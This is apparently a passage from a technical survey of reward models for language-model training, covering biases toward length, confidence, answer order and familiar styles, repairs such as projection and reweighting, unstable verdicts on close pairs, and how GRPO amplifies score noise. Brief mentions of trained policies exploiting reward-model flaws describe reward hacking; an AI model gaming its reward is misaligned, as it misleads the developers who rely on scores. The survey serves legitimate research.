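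The newer models' scores nevertheless rose with length on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. The two results are compatible because longer responses on that benchmark may often be better. But a developer who saw only the positive correlations might have added a length penalty and made the overcorrection worse.

### Hedging, answer order and familiar styles

Fein and colleagues also tested expressions of doubt, using four sets of questions that cover mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A sensible ranking would be

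correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the others. The models also usually scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. On GSM8K, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the hedged version in only 0.7% of cases. Penalising doubt is reasonable when the answer is right, but it rewards false confidence when the answer is wrong.

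The order of options in the prompt mattered too. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it can't favour the first of two responses, as a judge that reads both might, but it does read the prompt. When GSM8K prompts listed the possible answers in a sentence, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. The same model showed no gap on another dataset, BigBench. The newer models favoured options listed first, and the DeBERTa model favoured those listed last.

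The remaining test concerned styles typical of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues calculated

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of the other models' s(y | x)

where s is the log-probability that a language model assigns to a response, divided by the response's length in bytes. A high value means that model m finds the text more natural than the other models do. The researchers then correlated these values with the reward models' scores for 4,800 responses. The average strength of the correlation was weak, about 0.1, but text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher with all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues interpret this as contamination by familiar styles. Their test did not hold quality fixed, though, and text that a fairly capable model finds natural may be better on average. The evidence for this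 bias is therefore weaker than the evidence on length and hedging, where the substance stayed the same.

### Removing a direction from the internal state

To repair these biases, Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal state h. They collect responses that have a feature, such as verbosity, and matching responses that lack it. Subtracting the average internal state of the second group from that of the first gives a direction, which they scale to length 1 and call p. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

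h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, the setting in nearly all of their experiments, nothing along p remains. Substituting h′ into the reward head's weighted sum shows what happens to the score:

r′ = r − α (w · p)(p · h)

The correction is large when the reward head gives the feature a lot of weight and the response has a lot of it.

In the simplified laptop example, the curt correct answer and the polite wrong one both scored 1.5, with weights of 1 for correctness and 1.5 for courtesy. If p is exactly the courtesy direction, removing it changes the scores to 3 and −1.5, and the correct answer wins. But p is only an estimate, and if it were a mixture of 0.6 correctness and 0.8 courtesy, the same calculation would give the correct answer −0.3 and the wrong one 0.24, so the wrong answer would win. The method works only if the network represents the bias separately from the qualities the score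 should measure.

Length and hedging largely met that condition. AllenAI's accuracy on long correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on short ones stayed at about 82%. The average penalty for hedging the correct answer almost disappeared. The repaired models still scored a direct answer above a hedged one when they had identified the correct answer, and usually scored the hedged answer higher when they had not. The effect of answer order shrank less consistently. In the Llama-based Skywork model, the gap fell only from 24.3 points to 19.1.

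Removing the length direction eliminated the DeBERTa model's length bias, but it also removed the only signal the model had been using. Its accuracy on long correct answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as on short ones. For models with mild bias, the repair helped little in practice. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each GSM8K question, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. On RewardBench 2, the repair lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%.

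The method did not solve sycophancy, which here means scoring agreement with the user above the correct answer. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model had ranked correctly and added a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the agreement direction from the eight-billion-parameter, Qwen-based Skywork model reduced this harmful agreement on BigBench from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also reduced helpful agreement, where a correct suggestion fixes the model's mistake, from 57.0% to 16.8%, because the network represents both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

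Fein and colleagues also class model style as resistant, but their evidence is more indirect. They trained linear classifiers to detect each bias from the model's internal state, removed the direction each classifier used, and then retrained the classifiers. In the AllenAI model, detection of length bias fell from nearly perfect to chance. The first classifiers for style were only moderately accurate, which suggests that no single direction captures style. But the retrained ones detected little, so it is less certain that style would resist this kind of repair.

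### Other repairs from 2026

Other groups have intervened at different points. The results below concern only the reward model, because a policy trained on a repaired reward model may exploit some other flaw.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a method that adjusts individual neurons in a reward model. CIRM finds the neurons whose activity most closely tracks one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words copied from the prompt. When the reward model scores a response, CIRM holds these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values, so they contribute the same amount to every score. Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character and with a regression that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts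 the estimate.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the internal state alone and change the weights of the reward head:

w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C

C is the direction in which internal states vary with a feature such as length or confidence. BiasReducer's edit has the same algebraic effect on the score as Fein and colleagues' projection along C, with λ in place of α. Its new contribution is the way it chooses edits. It sets the strength for each feature by measuring how much the edit lowers accuracy on held-out pairs. For a new dataset, it then picks the features that most influence the scores, without using preference labels. This makes it easy to apply, but provides no way to check whether a feature's influence is legitimate. If longer answers really are better in the new dataset, BiasReducer may remove a dependence that was helping.

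In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) retrain a reward model after changing how much weight each training pair gets. They first sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model and record each copy's loss on a particular training pair and on a split of RM-Bench. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving that pair more weight in training should reduce the loss on the split. This predicted response is called a susceptibility. They calculate it for every pair, solve for the weights that should produce the change they want, and retrain the model on the reweighted data. Their basic target is better results on the hard split and worse results on the easy one. A finer target has separate goals for each subject area.

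The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench before and after each repair.

| Repair | Reward model | Easy | Hard | Average of all splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM | GRM, 2B | 86.7 → 86.2 | 45.7 → 47.6 | 68.0 → 68.6 |
| CIRM | FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 71.3 → 71.2 |
| Fixed length penalty | FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 49.8 → 59.6 | 71.3 → 73.0 |
| Length regression | FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 71.3 → 71.3 |
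| Reweighting, basic target | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 66.9 → 66.4 |
| Reweighting, finer target | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 82.0 | 42.4 → 52.6 | 66.9 → 68.6 |
| BiasReducer | Average of five | – | 52.5 → 60.8 | – |

A large gain on the hard split can be misleading on its own. The length regression raised FsfairX's accuracy by 30 points on the hard split but lowered it by 29 on the easy split. FsfairX became much more accurate when the correct response is the plainer one, so the regression reversed the bias instead of removing it. Reweighting with the basic target also exchanged accuracy on one split for an almost equal amount on the other, as the target specifies. BiasReducer beat a retraining method that reached 56.8% on the hard split, but its main results cover only that split, so they don't show whether its accuracy on the easy split fell. CIRM largely avoids the trade-off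 but changes very little. On FsfairX, the crude penalty per character raised the average more than CIRM did.

An advantage of reweighting over the other methods is that someone can read the training pair each weight belongs to. The basic target made the reward model worse at recognising that alarming but harmless questions are safe to answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of that damage to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing them. In response, they designed a finer target, which improved the RM-Bench average but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the basic target. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check because they used RM-Bench to define the targets.

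Reducing the weight of style does not teach a reward model to recognise errors. These repairs barely changed scores on the normal split, which measures that ability most directly. FsfairX rose from 75.7% to at most 77.1%, with the fixed length penalty. The Llama-based Skywork model improved from 74.7% in its 2024 version to 95.0% in the next, after its developers assembled a training set of 26 million preference pairs.

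## Unstable verdicts on responses of similar quality

A scalar reward model with fixed weights always gives the same prompt and response the same score, but its verdicts can still be unstable. Rewording a prompt or a response without changing its meaning may change which of two responses scores higher. Retraining the model with a different random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the initial weights, may have the same effect. Two reward models that are equally accurate on a benchmark may also disagree about which of two responses is better.

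A reward model's ranking of two responses reverses most easily when they are nearly equal in quality, because a small change in either score can swap their order. The training labels also tend to be least reliable on such pairs.

### What the labels record about a close pair

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group, who produced none of the training data and agreed about 77% of the time. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were not trained on 69.6% of the time, which is not far below the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, human annotators agreed slightly more often, on nearly 80% of 300 random samples.

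People are not fully consistent with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own past queries, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response again in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had called it much better, but in only 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that gap could be due to chance. The researchers still judged the "slightly better" labels too inconsistent to use, and tested their reward models only on the clear preferences.

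Some evidence does not link disagreement to how close two responses are in quality. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs, counting a tie as a separate label. Experts and crowdworkers also differed about as often when the language models that wrote the responses were closely matched in quality (48.1%) as when they were far apart (51.4%). But the gap between two models' average quality is a poor guide to the gap between two particular responses, since the weaker model sometimes writes the better one.

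Disagreement reaches the reward model through the Bradley-Terry loss. If a share p of people prefer the first response, the best-fitting margin is

log(p / (1 − p))

which is 2.2 for a 90/10 split, 0.41 for 60/40 and 0 for 50/50. A margin near zero is the correct output for a close pair, but it leaves the ranking exposed to small errors.

However, a single label doesn't record p, and neither does a majority vote, which gives a 55/45 split the same label as a unanimous choice. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead use the share of annotators who preferred each response, which requires several annotations per pair. Such data is scarce. Jha tried two further datasets but could use neither, because no item in the first was shown to more than one person and the annotators' identities had been removed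 from the second.

Close pairs can make up much of a dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several public datasets with a separate reward model and found that most pairs in one, HelpSteer, had similarly rated responses. A single label on such a pair has a large effect on training, whichever response it favours. At a margin of zero, the gradient of the loss has a size of 0.5, compared with 0.05 for a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 3. If the labels conflict, any surface feature that happens to correlate with them can determine which response the model scores higher. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a similar effect in which reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format.

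A margin near zero is also ambiguous. It may mean that people are evenly split or that the reward model has learned nothing that separates the two responses. Duan and colleagues object to single deterministic scores partly because such scores can't represent either kind of uncertainty.

### How often errors reverse a verdict

A simple model shows how quickly reliability falls as two responses get closer. Suppose that each score equals the response's true quality plus an error, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the better response leads by a true gap of d, the measured margin has an average of d and a standard deviation of s√2. The chance that it has the wrong sign is

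P(flip) = Φ(−d / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first column of results below uses s = 1. The other two relax one assumption each.

| True gap d | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.9 | Independent errors, plus 1 point for the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 1 | 24% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 33% | 71% |

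When two responses resemble each other, the reward model's errors on them are probably correlated, because whatever makes it overrate one will often make it overrate the other. This correlation prevents many wrong verdicts, but it helps less when the responses are closest in quality. The last column represents a bias, such as extra credit for length. For a pair close in quality, a bias of one point is enough to make the wrong order more likely than the right one.

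The model also assumes that each response has a single true quality, which is false if people want different things. The errors are random only across pairs, wordings or training runs. A given reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same pair of texts, so scoring them again doesn't average it out.

With s = 1, a reward model would have 98% accuracy on pairs with a gap of 3 and 56% on pairs with a gap of 0.2. It can therefore score well on a benchmark with few close pairs and still often rank close pairs wrongly. These errors do the least harm, because the two responses are almost equally good. They become more serious if training magnifies small differences in score, as GRPO can when it rescales the scores within a group.

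In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, with 25 human ratings per response. The scores of six leading reward models correlated less with the average human rating among responses of similar quality, and among responses on which raters disagreed. The same was true of language models used as judges. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the same amount of error lowers the correlation more when the true differences in quality are smaller.

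But some errors are large. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" in *Discretizing Reward Models*. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, so their names are equally correct, yet Skywork's 2024 reward model gave Hsieh −8.2 and Strýcová −1.7. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that difference implies that 99.8% of people would prefer "Strýcová". Robert Farah, who is also a correct answer because he won the men's doubles, scored −19.3, slightly below a wrong answer at −18.8.

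Viswanathan and colleagues then measured this on the part of RewardBench 2 where prompts can have several correct answers. They counted two scores as tied if the gap between them was at most 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. The 2024 Skywork model put correct answers above wrong ones in 99.2% of comparisons, but its scores were tied for only 42.4% of the pairs in which both answers were correct or both were wrong. For the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 model, the figures were 98.1% and 45.2%. A reward model can evidently separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly and still give equally good answers scores that differ widely and arbitrarily.

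### Rewording the prompt or the response

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models keep the same ranking when the user's request is phrased differently. Each of their 1,097 instances starts from one task, such as explaining what armed robbery is. Language models wrote four responses in distinct styles, for example a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that the response suited better than the other three did, plus two paraphrases of that prompt. Zhou and Li discarded paraphrases whose numerical representations were too far from the original's, and people inspected a random 20% of the instances.

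The evaluation covered 24 set-ups. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the suitable response scored above another one. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three phrasings ranked the four responses in the same order. Random rankings would agree 0.2% of the time.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B (scalar) | 69.97% | 57.95% |
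| Qwen3-235B, asked for a full ranking | 69.77% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked for a full ranking | 67.83% | 10.08% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rate each response | 58.08% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rate each response | 52.51% | 42.26% |

The Skywork model had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 models, and another scalar model was slightly more consistent, at 60.36%. Rephrasing the request changed even the best models' rankings in about 40% of cases. The measure is strict, because swapping the third and fourth responses counts as a failure even if the winner stays the same. Some paraphrases may also have changed the emphasis of the request enough to justify a different order.

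The much larger generative judges did worse, but the comparison put them at some disadvantage. Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before asking for a full ranking, so the 10% and 16% may reflect sensitivity to order as well as wording. The judges that rated responses separately could only use whole numbers from 1 to 10, and pairwise accuracy counted ties as errors. The scalar format does not guarantee consistency either, since scalar models ranged from 0.6% to 60.4%, almost the same range as the generative set-ups.

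Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, changed the responses as well as the prompts in RewardBench pairs, using 28 transformations intended to preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. These range from ordinary changes, such as paraphrases and typing errors, to adversarial ones, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of correct code. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one leading model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had partly relied on the format. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. The three generative models in the study were also brittle.

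Wu and colleagues then trained reward models of their own, adding a penalty for scoring a response y differently from its paraphrase ỹ:

penalty = α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The table compares accuracy on the original pairs with accuracy after all applicable transformations. The last column gives the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing alone, in percentage points.

| Type of task | Standard training | With the penalty | Loss from paraphrasing |
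|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | 4.9 → 5.5 |

The penalty made the scores more robust to many changes that the training had not included, but it reduced accuracy somewhat on the original pairs. It barely reduced the accuracy lost to paraphrasing on difficult chat, where the better response is harder to identify, and slightly increased that loss on reasoning. More verdicts changed than these figures show, because a pair that flips from wrong to right cancels one that flips from right to wrong.

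### Retraining the model or choosing another

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how reward models differ when only the random seed changes. They pretrained a language model on general text five times at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

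When a reward model chose the best of 16 responses, models with a different pretraining seed scored its choice significantly lower than it did. Their disagreement may therefore not be harmless, even if the best few responses are about equally good. Models with the same pretraining seed also overrated the chosen response, which suggests that they had inherited some of the same errors. Disagreement grew during RLHF, especially when a weak KL penalty let the policy drift from its starting point.

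Reward models can vary even when only the last layer is trained. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads trained independently on the same data, on top of a single frozen language model. Their scores differed, which would mean little on its own, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. But the margins between responses' scores also differed substantially, which changes the size of the predicted preference, though not necessarily its direction.

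Reward models from different developers can disagree for more reasons. In their study of single-token answers, Christian and colleagues compared how ten models ranked thousands of people, things and concepts. They used Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order oppositely. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, so they ordered roughly 78% of pairs the same way. The average between a reward model and the human ranking was only 0.29, or about 65% of pairs.

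Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for the sharpest disagreements. They collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, had ten reward models score them all, and rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For any two reward models A and B, they calculated

discrepancy = |(s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)) − (s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂))|

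for the available response pairs, where s is the rescaled score, and kept the ten pairs with the largest values. The 45 possible match-ups between reward models produced 450 disputes, which the language model Claude Sonnet 4 decided. Skywork's 2024 model with 27 billion parameters agreed with Claude in 91.6% of its disputes. The Llama-based model from Skywork-Reward-V2, which did so well on RM-Bench, came last with 24.9%, far below its position on RewardBench 2.

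That result does not mean the Llama-based model is usually wrong. Luo and colleagues selected pairs on which two models disagreed, so one model's win is normally the other's loss, and the ten agreement rates average 50%. The outcome also depends on a single judge's preferences. But the competition shows that instability is not limited to close scores. It selects pairs on which two models' margins are far apart, so a large margin from one reward model does not guarantee that another would agree.

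### Consistent scores and inconsistent preferences

Scalar scores are nevertheless consistent in ways that pairwise verdicts may not be. If response A scores higher than response B, and B scores higher than response C, then A must score higher than C. The order of presentation can't affect the scores either, because the model scores each response separately.

A judge that reads two responses and picks one guarantees neither a verdict that is independent of their order nor a consistent ranking across several responses. Jha tested three open-weight language models as judges on MultiPref, and they reversed their verdicts on 23.7%, 24.5% and 44.6% of the pairs when the responses swapped places. Changing only the required output format, from a small structured record to a single digit, left just 47.2% of one judge's verdicts the same. Developers can run every comparison in both orders, but this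 doubles the number of comparisons. Ranking eight responses takes eight scalar scores, compared with 28 pairwise comparisons or 56 in both orders, and the verdicts may still form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Transitivity doesn't make a ranking right, since sorting responses by length is also transitive. It can be a drawback when people's combined preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each user is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce these majorities, because the margins r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts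 an even split for every pair. A strict ranking could match at most 56% of the labels, while a judge that treated each pair separately could match 67%. The judge's verdicts would not identify a best answer either, so the developer would still have to decide what the policy should learn.

Differences between groups cause trouble even without a cycle. If 60% of users always want a short answer and 40% always want a detailed one, the fitted margin is 0.41, the same as if every user chose the short answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, a policy that started with even odds would end up favouring the short answer by 58 to 1, so the 40% would hardly ever get what they wanted. Real groups of raters do disagree in this way. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers.

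A scalar reward model can serve both groups if its input shows what the user wants. RMGAP tests this with requests that imply the preferred style, and the best model was right 70% of the time. Inferring preferences from background information appears to be harder. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, Skywork-Reward-V2 models given users' personal memories predicted an average of 58.8% of those users' clear preferences. A small model trained on other participants' choices predicted 72.8%, though some of that advantage may come from learning what these participants liked in general.

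## How PPO and GRPO turn small score errors into updates

Ranking two nearly equal responses in the wrong order does little harm if the policy barely changes as a result. How much it changes depends on the advantage, which PPO and GRPO both multiply by the gradient of each token's log-probability:

update = sum over tokens of A_t × ∇ log π(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens)

An advantage of 0.01 pushes a token's probability in the same direction as an advantage of 1, but with a hundredth of the strength. The probability ratio that PPO clips is normally 1 at the first step on a batch, so clipping only limits how far later steps can go and does not filter out unreliable updates.

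### The score's path through PPO

PPO receives the reward model's score at the last token of a response. Earlier tokens earn nothing of their own apart from the KL penalty, so PPO has to work backwards from one late number. It does this with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which relies on the value network's prediction V_t of the final score, given the text before token t. Leaving out the KL penalty and any discount for delay, GAE first computes how much each token changed the outlook:

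δ_t = V_(t+1) − V_t for every token except the last, and δ_T = score − V_T

It then adds up these changes from each token onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + …

Suppose a three-token response scores 2.0, and the value network predicted 1.2, 1.5 and 1.4 before the three tokens. The changes are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. With λ = 1, the advantages are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, which are the score minus each prediction. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6.

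In PPO, an error in the score directly enters the advantage estimates only at the last token, and its effect on a token k places earlier is multiplied by λ^k. With λ = 1, an error of 0.1 shifts every token's advantage by 0.1. With λ = 0.95, the shift a hundred tokens before the end is 0.0006. The error can still affect early tokens through the value network, which PPO trains on the same scores. If the reward model overrates responses with headings, the value network learns to predict a higher score once a heading appears, and the heading's tokens get a positive advantage.

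The value network also makes errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that when the network's predictions drift, the advantages drift too. With λ = 1, these errors add noise but no bias, because the prediction for a token does not depend on which token the policy chose. If the network predicts 1.5 for a prompt whose responses score between 2.00 and 2.03, PPO makes all of them more likely by about the same amount. With a smaller λ, the advantage also includes later predictions, which do depend on the chosen token, so consistent errors can push the policy in the wrong direction.

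*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) compares PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The mathematics runs used three versions of PPO, which gave the actual reward weights of almost zero, 14% and 51% in the first token's advantage for a long response. PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches. Larger batches average out random errors but not bias, and GRPO caught up as batch size increased. It matched the 51% version at 256 responses per update. From about 1,000, it matched the 14% version and overtook the version that relied most on the value network.

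These runs rewarded correct answers, so they show the effect of errors in the value network, not in a reward model. But the same reasoning applies to a reward model's scores. A larger batch averages out errors that vary randomly between responses, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference for longer ones.

Better training can make the value network more reliable. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) proposes a recipe that, among other changes, keeps the network's predictions within the range of possible rewards. On mathematics, the recipe matched or beat a group-based method while sampling one response per prompt instead of several. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range, so a developer would have to impose one to use this recipe with a scalar reward model.

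Many versions of PPO, including the one Wei and colleagues used, also rescale the advantages across the whole batch. This preserves proportions, so a difference of 0.01 between two advantages is still one hundredth as large as a difference of 1.

### Four close scores in GRPO

GRPO rescales within each group instead. Because it divides by the group's own standard deviation, the original size of the differences disappears.

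| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | 2.015 | 0.01118 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The first group might contain one bad answer, two mediocre ones and a good one. The second might contain four paraphrases of the same answer, whose scores differ for no good reason. GRPO pushes the policy equally hard in both cases. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 0.0001 shrinks the second group's advantages by less than 1%.

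*ViRA* (2026) states that multiplying all of a group's scores by any positive number, or adding any constant to them, does not change the advantages. Unless all the scores are identical, the average squared advantage in a group is 1.

This makes groups with close scores very sensitive to error. If the reward model gives the last response in the second group 1.99 instead of 2.03, its advantage falls from 1.34 to −1.34, and the best response is ranked worst. The same 0.04 error in the first group would lower the top advantage from 1.34 to 1.33.

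Small penalties can have large effects. *ViRA* describes a group of 12 correct answers with equal rewards, except for a tiny penalty on one. However small the penalty, that answer gets an advantage of −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1. A developer who adds a slight penalty for length could therefore punish a correct answer more severely than a wrong one.

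The division can also change which responses training favours on average. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with three equally likely responses whose rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Training on the rewards themselves makes the middle response less likely, because its reward is below the average of 1.33. If GRPO samples two responses at a time, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The middle response then gets a positive update when paired with the lowest-reward response and an equal negative update when paired with the highest, so its updates cancel on average.

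### When the differences are mostly noise

Small score differences can be meaningful, although the four-score example assumes they are not. In RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model scored the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. If those two sentences formed a group, GRPO would turn this small, correct difference into a strong update toward the correct sentence.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse when the division helps. They write each score as

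r_i = f_i + ε_i

where f_i is the response's true quality and ε_i is an error with variance τ². If the errors are independent of quality, the variance of a group's scores is roughly Var(f) + τ², and the division rescales this total to 1. The share that comes from noise is

τ² / (Var(f) + τ²)

Suppose the score errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true qualities in a group have a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for about 1% of the variance in scores. If they have a standard deviation of 0.01, noise accounts for about 99%. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives both groups the same average squared advantage, whereas without that division the second group's would be a hundredth of the first's.

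The division does harm by giving more weight to the groups whose rankings are least reliable. It doesn't make any individual ranking less accurate, because it multiplies signal and noise by the same factor.

Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division. They used 10,000 prompts from real conversations, eight responses per prompt and Athene-RM-8B, a Bradley-Terry scalar reward model.

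| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate corrected for length | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| NoveltyBench, number of distinct answers | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Removing the division improved quality and diversity. The error ranges for the two Arena-Hard results overlap slightly, and GPT-4o judged both quality benchmarks, but the gains are consistent. The gain in diversity was small, and even without the division, GRPO lost most of the variety the model had before training. In mathematics, where the rewards were 0 or 1 and contained no noise, the division made little difference.

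Amplified noise may have caused only part of the difference in the experiment, because removing the division also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Standard GRPO still produced large gains over the starting model, so the amplification did not prevent the policy from learning.

*AlphaBet* (2026) found a similar effect without a learned reward model. It trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events and rewarded it for the accuracy of its stated probabilities. Removing the division improved those probabilities but did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was right. The size of a reward carried information beyond its rank, and with the division the model's forecasts became too extreme.

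### How often the advantage has the wrong sign

Dividing by a positive number cannot turn a positive advantage into a negative one. Wrong signs arise earlier, when GRPO subtracts the group's mean from noisy scores. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean gets an advantage with the correct sign:

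P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

G is the number of responses. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of their true qualities divided by the variance of the errors. The term 1 − 1/G appears because GRPO subtracts a mean that includes each response's own error. With eight responses, the chance of a correct sign is 78% at an SNR of 0.5, 86% at 1, 93% at 2 and 98% at 4.

Score errors are more likely to give a response's advantage the wrong sign when its true quality is closer to the group mean. If four responses had true qualities of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the outer two would get the correct sign 57% of the time and the inner two 52%. If the true qualities were 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same errors would almost never change a sign. The chance of a wrong sign is the group version of the flip probability for pairs, and dividing by the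 group's standard deviation determines how strongly the policy acts on the resulting sign.

Zheng and colleagues call their formula a best case, partly because real errors are correlated between responses to the same prompt. But correlated errors are harmful only when some of the responses share them and others don't, as when the longer ones get extra credit. An error that all the responses share cancels when GRPO subtracts their mean score.

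In their own measurements, language models acted as judges and scored travel plans for groups of people with conflicting wishes. Changing only the order in which a plan discussed the travellers raised one judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. Text verdicts can therefore add noise to GRPO, as scalar reward models can.

GRPO training with a judge that gave each plan a single, noisy overall score still raised the usefulness of the policy's plans from 6.17 to 6.50, but their fairness to different travellers fell from 48.1 to 46.4. Training with a steadier scoring method raised usefulness to 7.07 and fairness to 49.8. That method also changed how much each traveller's wishes counted, so lower noise may not explain the whole improvement.

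### Image generators and Reddit recommendations

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same fault in training image generators. The reward models often gave similar images nearly identical scores, and GRPO's division then enlarged the gaps. As training continued, scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark pictures. Wang and colleagues blame the decline on the enlarged gaps, which they call an "illusory advantage".

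The division can explain why the policy moved so fast, but not why it moved towards darker images. Random errors would have made some images darker and others lighter, so a steady drift requires a reward model that consistently scores darker images slightly higher. Wang and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that shrinking the advantages would only slow the policy's movement towards the reward model's flaws.

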